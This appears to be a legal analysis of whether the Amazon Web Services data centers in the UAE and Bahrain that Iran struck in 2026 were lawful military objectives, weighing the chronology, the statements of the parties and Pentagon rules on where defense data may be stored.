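# Commercial data centers as military targets under the law of armed conflict: the Iranian strikes on Amazon Web Services in 2026

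## The strikes and the law that applies to them

In March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a drone strike near a third AWS data center, in Bahrain, damaged it. AWS is the part of Amazon that rents out computing power and storage over the internet. The attacks came in the first days of a war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis in the online national security law journal Just Security, describes them as unprecedented and perhaps the first attack on commercial data centers by a party to an armed conflict.

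The legal dispute is over whether these buildings were military objectives or civilian objects. Under the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, a military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage. Every other object is civilian, and no party to a war may attack it. A cloud data center is hard to classify because a single building can serve a bank, a hospital and an army at once, and outsiders can seldom tell which of them it serves. No public information shows that any military was using the three Amazon sites.

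### How a cloud region is built

A data center is a building that houses networked computer servers and the power, cooling and cabling they need. A cloud provider rents out capacity on those servers, so a company or ministry can run programs and store data without owning the hardware. Each of these programs or sets of data is called a workload, and one building can hold the workloads of unrelated customers.

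Amazon groups its sites into geographic regions, including one in the UAE and one in Bahrain. It divides each region into availability zones, which The New Arab's *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* describes as clusters of data centers. Amazon keeps the zones apart so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others. The UAE region has three zones.

The loss of one building is therefore supposed to matter little. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told Fortune (2026) that other data centers in the same zone can take over, and that such handovers happen every day to balance the load, mostly unnoticed. Some services also run across zones, and AWS (2026) explained on its public status page that its main storage service can survive the total loss of one zone. For most of a day after the first strike in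 the UAE, that service worked normally, and Amazon reported no effect on customers who ran their applications in several zones. Then a second zone was hit and failed, which came close to stopping the whole region. Storage errors rose sharply and customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region, although machines already running in the third zone kept going.

Amazon's notices identify zones by code and give no addresses. This makes legal assessment harder, because lawyers have to classify each object separately. A military workload in one building does not make another building a target unless the provider has copied the workload there, and the system is designed for such copying.

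### Chronology of the attacks

On 28 February the United States and Israel struck targets across Iran and, The Stack reported, killed its leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. The same day Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states, including the UAE and Bahrain. Its targets included US military facilities and other sites. According to Just Security, the drones that reached Amazon's buildings in the UAE were Shahed 136s, which carry a warhead and destroy themselves on impact.

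Reports date the strikes on Amazon to 1, 2 or 3 March. Most of the differences come from time zones, because Amazon writes its notices in Pacific time, which was eleven or twelve hours behind the Gulf.

| Event | Local time | Pacific time |
|---|---|---|
| "Objects" strike the first UAE site | 1 March, about 4:30 pm | 1 March, about 4:30 am |
| Amazon reports errors in one Bahrain zone | 2 March, 8:56 am | 1 March, 9:56 pm |
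| Amazon confirms a power failure in a second UAE zone | 2 March, 10:46 am | 1 March, 10:46 pm |
| Amazon first attributes the damage to drones | 3 March, 4:19 am (UAE) | 2 March, 4:19 pm |

The first UAE strike therefore took place on 1 March, whichever time zone is used. In a later notice, AWS said the zone lost power at about 4:00 rather than 4:30, which does not change the date. Firefighters cut the power to the building and its generators while they put out the fire.

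The second UAE strike is harder to date because Amazon has never given the time. On the evening of 1 March, local time, the company still said the other two zones were working normally, and it reported new problems just before ten the next morning. The drone most likely hit on the morning of 2 March in the Gulf, when it was still 1 March at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. Just Security dates both UAE strikes to 1 March, which fits Pacific time better than local time.

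Reports also leave some doubt about how the second building was damaged. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* relays a Business Insider report about two Amazon buildings. One, DXB62, flooded with more than an inch of water. The other, DXB61, shut down on 1 March after an "indirect impact" and a small fire. Amazon stated that drones "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE. Its notices do not match building codes to zones, so DXB61 could be one of those two, loosely described, or another building. Amazon's statement is the better evidence for the number of direct hits because the company had access to the sites and made the claim in its own name.

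The date of 3 March comes from the disclosure in which Amazon first mentioned drones. Until then, the company had written only of objects, sparks and a "localized power issue". The Stack counted nearly 36 hours between the first report of disruption and that disclosure.

Amazon's notice described the Bahrain incident differently, as a drone strike "in close proximity to one of our facilities". That rules out a direct hit but does not establish what the drone was aimed at. Just Security could not tell whether it narrowly missed the data center or was meant for something else nearby, and nothing since has settled this. Iranian media claimed the attacks on Amazon's centers for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that runs much of Iran's missile and drone program. But a claim made afterwards is weak evidence of what the operators were aiming at, particularly when it presents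 a possible miss as a success.

On 23 March, an Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that drone activity in the area had disrupted AWS's Bahrain region (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). When the news agency AFP asked the next day, the company gave no location and no account of damage (Arab News, 2026, *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*). It is unknown whether a drone hit or damaged an Amazon building on 23 March.

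A clearer report dates from the start of April. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) cites a Financial Times report, based on a person familiar with the matter, that an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain* places the strike at a site in Hamala belonging to Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications company, where Amazon kept equipment. MEA Tech Watch is a minor outlet drawing on other regional reports, and Amazon has not confirmed the location. If the location is right, the building was also a telecom site, and an assessment of its legal status would have to consider what Batelco did there. The strike came a day after the IRGC had threatened US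 technology companies by name, so a deliberate attack on Amazon is a more natural reading here than for the drone of 2 March.

In September AWS wrote that the first Bahrain zone was damaged in March and that the region became unavailable after a second zone was disrupted in April. One customer's log only roughly matches this. Kong, a software company, had a service on Amazon's Bahrain machines. Its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) shows that it was already working with fewer zones than usual when errors rose across its services on 23 March, and that by 2 April it had no date for restoration. Either the second zone began to fail some days before April, or the March errors came from further disruption to a region already short of capacity. Amazon's dates deserve more weight, since Kong could see only its own service.

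On 30 April Amazon said that its Bahrain region was unavailable, that its UAE region could not support customers reliably, and that repairs would take several months. By mid-September it had given up on recovering some of the data in both regions.

The last reported attack is the least certain. On 21 July the IRGC announced that it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, using cruise missiles according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Williams (2026), in *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*, repeats the claim and Iran's explanation that it was answering US attacks on civilian infrastructure. Amazon's public notices do not mention a July strike, and its September account of Bahrain mentions only the damage of March and April. Missiles may well have hit a building, but it is unclear what they could have put out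 of action, because the region had already been out of service for months.

The wider war continued after the spring. On the night of 20 to 21 July, the United States launched a new series of strikes, citing Iranian attacks on merchant shipping as justification, while Iran reported hitting US radar and air defense sites in the Gulf. In mid-September, Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, still described the situation as escalating and expected further attacks on Amazon's sites. A ceasefire would affect the future risk to those sites but not the legal assessment of past strikes, because whether a target is a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time of each attack.

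### The right to go to war and the rules for fighting it

The United Nations Charter governs the decision to use force, and the law of armed conflict governs the conduct of the fighting. Article 2(4) of the Charter prohibits force between states, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense. The law of armed conflict binds aggressor and victim alike. A practical reason for keeping the two separate is that nearly every government at war maintains that its cause is lawful. If the law allowed looser rules for the side with the better cause, both sides would claim them, and civilians on both sides would lose their protection.

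Whether the strikes on Amazon complied with the rules on targeting does not depend on which side committed aggression. Even if the American and Israeli attack of 28 February was aggression, that would not by itself have made it lawful for Iran to bomb an American company's buildings. Some of the buildings Iran hit in the Gulf states could still have been lawful targets even if its bombardment of those states was aggression. Just Security therefore leaves aside the lawfulness of Iran's resort to force and examines only the rules on targeting.

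Those rules apply only if an armed conflict exists. The threshold between states is low, since an international armed conflict begins when one state engages in hostilities with another, even without a declaration of war. The standard authority is the 1995 decision on jurisdiction in the Tadić case, by the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Iran's attacks on the UAE and Bahrain met this threshold on 28 February, before any drone or missile reached an Amazon site.

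### Neutrality

The UAE and Bahrain did not join the attack on Iran, but both host American bases, which raises the question of neutrality. A neutral state stays out of a war between others. The warring states must not bring the fighting onto its territory, and in return it must not let either side use that territory for military operations. If it cannot or will not prevent such use, many lawyers accept that the other side may act against the enemy forces there. Iran could make that argument for a strike on a US base in Bahrain, as Just Security concedes.

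The data centers are different because they were not US military facilities. In Just Security's view, Iran's bombardment of targets like these "undeniably" started an armed conflict with the two host states. The buildings were in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and neither government had agreed to the strikes. Even if Iran's quarrel was with an American company, armed force against a state's territory is force against that state, whoever owns the property.

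Accepting the reply would change little. Iran was in any case fighting an international armed conflict with the United States, and the ban on attacking civilian objects applied in that conflict too. The argument about neutrality concerns where a state may fight and does not expand the kinds of objects it may attack. Even if a host state had forfeited its neutrality by sheltering American forces, its banks and data centers would not have become military objectives as a result.

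A conflict with the host states would widen the range of armed forces whose use of the buildings could make them military targets. If Iran was at war with the UAE and Bahrain as well as with the United States and Israel, an Emirati air defense program running on Amazon's servers could contribute to military action against Iran just as an American one could. Investigators who look only for a Pentagon workload may therefore miss the relevant customer.

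### Treaty and custom

The most detailed written rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The UAE and Bahrain are parties to it, but Iran, the United States and Israel are not. A treaty binds only its parties, so the Protocol does not govern Iran's strikes as a treaty.

Customary law applies even where the Protocol does not. It consists of rules that bind all states because states follow them and accept them as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of armed conflict, set out to collect these rules in a study of customary humanitarian law. Rule 7 of the study covers the distinction between civilian objects and military objectives, Rule 14 covers proportionality, and Rule 15 covers precautions. The US Department of Defense covers the same subjects in its *Law of War Manual*,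 where it accepts the definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) of the Protocol. The United States never joined the Protocol and has no treaty obligation to accept this definition, so its acceptance is good evidence that the definition is customary law.

Lawyers still quote the Protocol, although it does not formally apply here, because its wording is the best available statement of a customary rule that binds Iran anyway. The details of customary law are less settled. The ICRC's study is influential but not binding, and states disagree on some points that matter greatly for data centers, such as how to count the civilian parts of a building that also serves an army.

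An assessment of a strike on a data center takes four steps:

- Status: the attacker must establish that the building is a military objective, by its use or its intended future use, and not a civilian object.
- Doubt: on the prevailing view, an attacker who is unsure of the building's status must treat it as civilian.
- Proportionality: even against a military objective, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
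- Precautions: the attacker must verify the target and take all feasible steps to avoid civilian harm, or at least to keep it to a minimum.

This order of analysis suits the two UAE sites, which drones hit directly. Whether it suits the Bahrain incident of 2 March depends on what the operators were aiming at, which is unresolved. If they meant to hit the data center and missed, they attacked it, and its status comes first. If they were aiming at something else, the assessment begins with that other target. Damage to the Amazon building, if the building was civilian, is then relevant only under the rules on proportionality and precautions, as harm the attacker should have foreseen and tried to limit.

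## What Iran, the Gulf governments and Amazon said

The legal status of the Amazon buildings depends on facts that outsiders can't easily check. Iran knows what information its commanders had when they chose the targets. The UAE and Bahrain know whether their own forces ran workloads in the buildings, and Amazon knows at least who its customers were. Their public statements reveal little of this. Iran gave several reasons for attacking Amazon, some of which conflict. The Gulf governments condemned attacks on civilian infrastructure in general, and Amazon wrote about damage and repairs.

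### Iran's explanation of the first strikes

Several bodies speak for Iran, with different degrees of authority. The president and the ambassador to the United Nations represent the state abroad. Khatam al-Anbiya Central Headquarters is the unified military command. The IRGC is a branch of the armed forces, so its official statements count in international law as those of a state organ. The news agencies Fars and Tasnim are close to the IRGC, and their posts may reflect its views, but they do not automatically commit Iran to a legal position.

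Fars gave the first explanation, on Telegram, within days of the strikes. It wrote that Iran had acted "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports this as a reason for deliberately striking the Bahrain site. TechRadar's *Iran state media claims strikes on AWS data centers were deliberate* quotes a longer extract, which also covers the two buildings in the UAE.

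Taken literally, the post means that Iran attacked to find out whether the centers served its enemies, which implies that it did not already know. Just Security reads it that way and finds it unclear how a bombing could have revealed such a role. But the verb may partly result from translation. TechRadar used Google Translate, and according to The Intercept, Iranian state television said the motive was to highlight the centers' role. If so, Iran believed it already knew of a military role and was claiming that the buildings were military objectives because of their use. Neither version identifies an armed force or a workload.

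Two commentators attribute a more specific argument to Iran. Abuwasel (2026) writes in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that Iranian state media called the sites legitimate targets because the US military used AI systems hosted on AWS, such as Anthropic's Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. The policy adviser Subimal Bhattacharjee also writes, in an opinion piece for NDTV, that Iran explicitly cited American military workloads on AWS. Neither quotes an Iranian text, and the wording Fars published is vaguer. The more specific argument would be legally stronger because it identifies a user and a function. But it would still be about Amazon's cloud as a whole, and under the law each building's status depends on what that building was doing.

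### The widening list of targets

On 8 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologized for the attacks on the Gulf states and promised there would be no more. The same day a spokesman for the military command said that "every point that serves as the origin of aggression against Iran" was a legitimate target. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reports both statements and says that the attacks continued.

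The command's wording fits an airbase from which aircraft take off to bomb Iran. It could cover a data center only if a building that runs software used in an attack counts as the origin of that attack, and the spokesman did not say whether it does. An IRGC general, Ebrahim Jabbari, went much further, saying that Iran would "hit all economic centers in the region", without tying this to any military use.

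On 11 March Tasnim published a list of about 30 sites belonging to companies including Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, which it called "enemy technology infrastructure". According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 29 technology facilities on Iran's expanded list, in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the UAE. Many were offices or research centers. Bhattacharjee mentions Google's office in Dubai, Nvidia's research center in Haifa and an IBM laboratory in Be'er Sheva.

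Desmarais (2026) reports in *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* that Tasnim picked most of the sites because they helped to develop AI or coordinated cloud services in the region. It accused only four offices, belonging to Oracle, IBM and Google, of providing infrastructure to "military entities". Amazon's data centers in the UAE, which Iran had bombed ten days earlier, were also on the list, but Tasnim still did not give a military user as the reason for targeting them. Developing AI or coordinating cloud services is ordinary commercial work, and a building used for it remains civilian unless the work makes an effective contribution to military action.

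The statement that Iran's legitimate targets increase as the regional war expands into an "infrastructure war" was published with the list and is often quoted as Iranian doctrine. Bhattacharjee attributes it to the Khatam al-Anbiya command. Adnkronos' *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran’s crosshairs* (2026), a same-day news report, attributes a very similar sentence to Tasnim, a news agency. The difference matters because only the command can state Iran's position. The same-day report is probably more reliable, so it is doubtful that the command ever said this.

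The sentence does not describe the law, whoever wrote it. More buildings can become military objectives during a long war if armed forces start using them, but each has to meet the definition separately. An American or Israeli attack on Iranian infrastructure does not change the legal status of a data center in Dubai.

The threats soon extended to companies with no obvious link to computing. On 14 March the IRGC warned the United States to "evacuate all American industries in the region", and an IRGC-affiliated outlet listed American investment and consulting firms with offices in Dubai's financial district as legitimate targets. Human Rights Watch responded that American ownership or ties do not by themselves make a company a military objective, a principle that also applies to Amazon.

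### Iran's account to outsiders

Human Rights Watch wrote to the Iranian authorities on 10 March about the attacks on Gulf states. The authorities gave a different account in their reply, saying that Iran's "defensive operations" targeted "United States military bases and facilities in the region" and were not directed against the sovereignty or territory of any neighbor.

This is hard to reconcile with the Fars post, because if Iran was aiming only at American military sites, it should not have been aiming at Amazon. The two statements would be consistent if a commercial building that the US military uses counts as a military facility. NDTV's *Iran Claims It Attacked Amazon Data Centre In Bahrain* reports that Iran claims the right to strike any facility in the Middle East that the US military uses for attacks on Iran. But the part of the reply that Human Rights Watch published does not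 include this argument or mention Amazon. The government's written answer is better evidence of Iran's legal position than a Telegram post, but it is less credible about what Iran hit, because the IRGC itself later announced strikes on Amazon.

Iran also complained to the United Nations about the UAE. Reuters (2026) reported on 19 March that Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, had accused the UAE of letting the United States use its territory for strikes, called this an "internationally wrongful act" and asked for compensation. *Iran submits UN complaint over alleged UAE role in US-Israeli attacks* (Shafaq News) reports that on 27 March he lodged a formal protest that also covered Emirati airspace and reserved a right to respond, including in self-defense. These claims concern one state's responsibility to another and the right to use force, so they do not bear on whether the Amazon buildings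 were military objectives.

### The March threat and the April strike

On 31 March the IRGC threatened 18 companies by name. The full list in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026) omits Amazon but includes Microsoft, Google, Apple, Oracle and Palantir, as well as the carmaker Tesla, the bank JP Morgan and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi.

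The IRGC accused American technology companies of being "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets". It said that from 8 pm Tehran time on 1 April it would destroy company facilities "in exchange for every assassination in Iran" (Business Recorder, *Iran Guards say will target US tech firms if more leaders killed*, 2026). It told employees to leave their workplaces and people living within a kilometer to evacuate.

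The accusation concerns how the data centers are used, and it is strong in principle, because a data center that helps an enemy find and track people it intends to kill contributes to military action. But the IRGC accused 18 companies at once, without connecting the accusation to any building, and then tied the number of attacks to the number of killings. This is how a reprisal works. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that a state commits to force its enemy to stop breaking the law. Additional Protocol I forbids reprisals against civilian objects but does not bind Iran. States disagree on whether customary law contains the same ban, and even those that allow such reprisals attach strict conditions, including that other means have failed. If Iran really believed the companies' buildings were military objectives, it had no legal need to wait for an assassination, because a military objective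 is open to attack whether or not the enemy has just killed someone.

On 2 April the IRGC announced that it had destroyed Amazon's cloud center in Bahrain, although it had left Amazon off the list two days before. Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the IRGC called this its first action against American and Israeli "espionage" firms, in retaliation for assassinations. Calling it the first seems inconsistent with the earlier claim to have deliberately struck three Amazon sites in March, though the IRGC may have meant only the first attack of a new campaign.

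The IRGC gave more than one purpose for the strike. bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) quotes it as speaking of "disabling the terror machine", which at least resembles a claim of military advantage. Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* quotes it as referring to "American intelligence companies specializing in information technology". But Asia-Plus' *Iran announced a strike on Amazon's data center in Bahrain* reports that the IRGC also described the strike as a warning, with harsher punishment to follow if the killings went on. In the legal sense, a military advantage has to come from depriving the enemy's forces of what the building does for them, so frightening an enemy government into changing its policy does not count.

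### The July claims

The IRGC's announcement of 21 July mixed the same two kinds of reason. The IRGC presented the attack on Amazon as a response to an American strike on a nuclear power plant under construction at Darkhovin, in southwestern Iran, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Euronews' *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) adds that in the same statement the IRGC claimed hits on American air defenses and radars elsewhere in Bahrain. Those would be military objectives by their nature, but the IRGC did not explain why the data center belonged in the same category.

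On 24 July, NDTV reports, the IRGC again announced that it had destroyed an Amazon building in Bahrain, this time calling it an "intelligence data centre" that played a major part in supplying information to the American army. This is the plainest claim of military use that Iran is reported to have made about a particular Amazon building. It came almost five months after the first strikes, so it is poor evidence of what Iranian commanders knew in March. The IRGC had already announced the destruction of Amazon's Bahrain center in April and on 21 July. It may have been hitting different buildings, but the repetition is a reason to distrust its descriptions.

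By September the emphasis was again on nationality and revenge. Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster's English-language channel, headlined its report on the lasting damage *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026).

In these statements, Iran did not name the military unit or program it believed was using Amazon's machines, or explain how it had checked this. It also did not mention the banks and other civilian customers that relied on the same buildings. It came closest to acknowledging civilians in its evacuation warning of 31 March, which it addressed to the staff and neighbors of companies other than Amazon.

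### The Gulf governments and the Security Council

The Gulf states argued from the start that Iran had no right to attack them. On 2 March the UAE summoned Iran's ambassador and rejected any justification for the attacks. A minister of state also told him that the UAE would not allow the use of its territory for military action against Iran, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Summons Iranian Ambassador and Delivers Note of Protest* (2026). Six days later, the government described itself as in a state of defense in the ministry's *Statement by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026).

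Bahrain, then an elected member of the UN Security Council, took the case to the Council on behalf of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a bloc of six Gulf monarchies. The Security Council adopted *Resolution 2817 (2026)* on 11 March by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. According to Stein (2026), who reprints the text, 135 states co-sponsored it. The resolution condemned Iran's attacks as a breach of international law, affirmed the right of self-defense against them and deplored "the deliberate targeting of civilians and civilian objects". It thus covers both the right to go to war and the rules for fighting it.

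The UAE continued to make this argument in other forums. Its envoy told the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva on 24 March that Iran had fired more than 2,000 missiles and drones at the country, according to Khaleej Times' *'26 days of terrorist Iranian attacks'* (2026). On 30 March its foreign minister called the targeting of civilian infrastructure a red line, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Abdullah bin Zayed Condemns the Targeting of Civilian Infrastructure and Civilian Facilities* (2026). Gulf News' *UAE urges Security Council to enforce resolutions and protect navigations* reports that an Emirati minister later complained to the Security Council that Iran was ignoring the resolution.

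The table lists the places that these speakers described as civilian.

| Date | Speaker | Places named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | UAE, to Iran's ambassador | Residential areas, airports, ports, service facilities | UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| 8 March | UAE foreign ministry | Infrastructure and civilian sites | UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| 11 March | UN Security Council | Airports, energy installations, food production and distribution, critical civilian infrastructure, residential areas | Stein |
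| 24 March | UAE, at the Human Rights Council | Airports, residential areas, civilian sites | Khaleej Times |
| 30 March | UAE foreign minister | Schools, universities, hospitals, desalination plants, energy facilities, transport hubs, residential areas | UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| After 11 March | UAE, at the Security Council | Ports, airports, energy facilities, telecommunications networks, food production and distribution | Gulf News |

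None of these speakers mentioned data centers, cloud computing or Amazon; the closest reference was to "telecommunications networks". The phrase "critical civilian infrastructure" is broad enough to include a data center that banks depend on, but the Security Council did not define it. The Council found in general terms that Iran had targeted civilian objects, without classifying any particular building. Although the resolution is good evidence of how most states saw Iran's campaign, it does little to establish the legal status of the two Amazon sites in the UAE.

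The governments' letters to the Security Council might contain more. The earliest, which Bahrain sent for the GCC, is dated 28 February, before the strikes on Amazon. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Welcomes UN Security Council Adoption of Resolution Condemning Iran’s Attacks* (2026) refers to several letters detailing the scale and impact of the attacks, but its summary does not discuss individual sites.

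In the same statement, the UAE declared Iran liable for all injury and damage, a claim for reparation that could in principle extend to Amazon's buildings. Six days later, the UAE's envoy in Geneva said the resolution itself stressed this liability, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE Rejects Characterization of Iran's Attacks as "Retaliatory"* (2026). The resolution contains no such clause, so the claim rests on the UAE's own authority and on the general law of state responsibility.

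Bahrain said even less about Amazon. Its interior ministry confirmed the fire of 1 April in a post that mentioned only "a facility of a company" (reproduced in Hit 96.7's *Fire breaks out at company facility in Bahrain after Iranian attack*, 2026). Bahraini officials had not commented on the IRGC's July claims when Euronews and NDTV reported them, and neither Bahrain nor the UAE had answered Human Rights Watch's letter by the time the organization published.

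One Gulf authority, Dubai's media office, did comment publicly on a data center. When the IRGC announced on 2 April that it had also hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, the office called the report false, according to Xinhua. Its denial concerned whether a strike had taken place, not whether the building would have been a lawful target.

No Gulf government in these statements denied that armed forces used the Amazon sites. The UAE's promise about its territory comes closest, but it covers only military action launched from the country. It leaves open whether a foreign military or the UAE's own forces rented computing power there. The lack of a denial is not an admission, since the Gulf states were dealing with deaths and damage to homes and airports and had little reason to single out an American company's servers.

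### Amazon

Amazon first attributed the damage to drones on 2 March, Pacific time. It described structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting. It expected a "prolonged" recovery, GDN Online reported. Amazon did not call the buildings civilian or the strikes unlawful in its notices, or make any other legal claim.

Amazon's statements became less specific after that. In late March its spokesperson mentioned only "drone activity", according to Asia-Plus's report on the April strike. Its spring notice on the UAE, quoted in Mobile Europe's *Amazon says UAE, Bahrain data centres will take months to repair*, described damage "as a result of the conflict in the Middle East" and advised customers to move to other regions. After the July claims, its status page still listed the Bahrain region only as unavailable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck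 and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*.

On 15 September, when Amazon acknowledged permanent data loss, it also said that it was replacing damaged infrastructure in the UAE and had notified "the relevant authorities", whom it did not name. Markovic reports that the company promised more news on Bahrain in early 2027 and said it was committed to its customers there in the long term. This contradicts Iranian state television, which claimed in April that Amazon had said it was leaving the region.

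None of these notices identifies the customers who used the damaged buildings. AWS also declined to comment on Iran's claim that the sites supported military and intelligence work, Fortune reported on 9 March. Microsoft had denied any hits or outages when Iran claimed to have targeted its facilities too, Abuwasel writes. That denial concerned only damage, which is easier for a company to address than who uses its servers.

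Amazon's silence is weak evidence for either side, because a company might refuse to discuss whose workloads it hosts whether or not it had military customers at a site. The Intercept points out that cloud providers seldom disclose where their Pentagon facilities are, partly because an enemy would want to attack them. Amazon might also be unable to give a complete answer. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque to the providers themselves. Amazon can see which customer is paying for a machine but may not know what the customer is using it for.

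## What is known about military use of the Amazon sites

The evidence that an armed force was using the Gulf data centers when the drones hit them is circumstantial. Amazon works for the Pentagon and for the governments of Israel, Bahrain and the UAE, and American forces reportedly used an AI model that runs on Amazon's cloud. But no public evidence shows that any of the damaged buildings held a military workload, and the Pentagon's rules make it less likely that American forces had one there.

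In their Just Security analysis, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt found no public reports that any state in the war had stored military data or run military AI at Amazon's Gulf sites. Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, found no indication of present or planned military AI there and no public information to support Iran's claim. The UN's disarmament research institute reached the same view in late April in *Clouds of war* (UNIDIR, 2026), as did Buzatu (2026) in *Bombing Clouds*. All four relied on public information, and Buzatu relied partly on Just Security, so they are not separate investigations. They show only that no proof had become public in the weeks after the strikes. If an army had been using the buildings, military and commercial secrecy would have kept the evidence from the public.

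The outages are also inconclusive evidence of military use. The Intercept could not establish whether they had hindered any military, and a military customer with copies in another region might have continued with little visible disruption.

The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) reported that in July Iran again tied Amazon to the American military, saying it was targeting the company's Bahrain hub because US forces used AI on Amazon's platform. The newspaper also reported that satellite images supported Iran's latest claims to have struck Amazon's data centers. Such images cannot show whose programs ran inside the buildings. The Bahrain region was already out of service by then.

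### Amazon's work for the Pentagon

The US Defense Department buys cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle under a contract called the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). Moffet and Travers attribute the demand for such services to modern armed forces collecting more sensor data than their own servers can process. The contract is solid evidence that Amazon supports American military operations somewhere, but very weak evidence that its sites in Dubai or Bahrain do. A contract alone also does not make any particular building a target.

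Public information about the contract's sites suggests that they are not in the Gulf. The Intercept reports that Microsoft reserves two cloud regions for the Pentagon, run from data centers in Iowa and Virginia, and that Oracle has Pentagon facilities in Chicago, Phoenix and Virginia. Amazon also has regions for the Pentagon's exclusive use but does not disclose their locations. The UAE and Bahrain regions cannot be among them, because Amazon sells those to banks, app makers and other ordinary customers.

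However, the Pentagon does not do all its computing in reserved regions. Google says the Pentagon uses both Google's general public cloud and isolated networks, depending on how sensitive the data is. If the Pentagon uses Amazon in the same way, some of its less sensitive work could run in a commercial region. The Pentagon's rules about location determine whether that region could be outside the United States.

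### The rule on where defense data may be kept

Under the Defense Department's purchasing regulations, known as DFARS, the department's cloud companies must keep all government data in the 50 states, the District of Columbia or outlying US areas (*239.7602-2 Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*). The exceptions are data on the department's own premises and data that an authorizing official has allowed the company to keep elsewhere. In the second case, the contracting officer must notify the company in writing.

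A standard contract clause, DFARS's *252.239-7010 Cloud Computing Services* (2023), imposes the same duty on contractors and requires them to pass it on to subcontractors who may use cloud services. The clause defines government data as any information the government creates or obtains in the course of official business, which would include drone video and intercepted messages as well as payroll records.

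The clause also requires contractors to follow a security guide from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing. The January 2025 edition, DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), requires that data "stored and processed" for the department stay in facilities under exclusive US legal jurisdiction, to prevent foreign governments and individuals from seizing or misusing the data. An American base abroad may qualify, depending on the agreement with the host state, but a commercial building in Dubai would not.

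DISA also sets rules on sharing, which become stricter as the data becomes more sensitive:

- Some unclassified data can sit on the same hardware as other customers' data, provided that software keeps them strongly separated.
- More sensitive unclassified data needs hardware physically separate from that of customers outside the federal government.
- Data classified up to Secret needs dedicated hardware in a facility approved for classified work.

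The department can treat a locked room or cabinet inside a commercial data center as an extension of its own premises, but DISA applies the location rule there too. The guide makes an exception for content delivery networks, which keep temporary copies of data close to users and may hold nonsensitive Pentagon data anywhere in the world. Some of that data could therefore have been in the Gulf without special permission, and finding it there would prove little about military operations.

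These rules are good evidence of the department's normal practice but much weaker evidence that no exception existed. Klonowska and Schmitt knew of no authorization for the Gulf sites, but the regulation requires only written notice to the company, not publication. Commanders might also ask for an authorization during a war in the region. There is also some doubt about which edition of the guide applies to Amazon's contract, because the clause normally refers to the edition in force when the Pentagon invited bids.

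The regulations cover the Defense Department's contracts. They do not restrict what the UAE, Bahrain or Israel may do with Amazon's machines.

### Claude in the war against Iran

The most specific evidence of American military use of Amazon's cloud during the war concerns Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Intercept reported that American forces used Claude to speed up airstrikes against Iran. Buzatu cites a Washington Post report that AI systems helped them identify, locate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The US government had by then labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military would keep using Claude for up to six months, so the label did not end its use before the strikes on Amazon.

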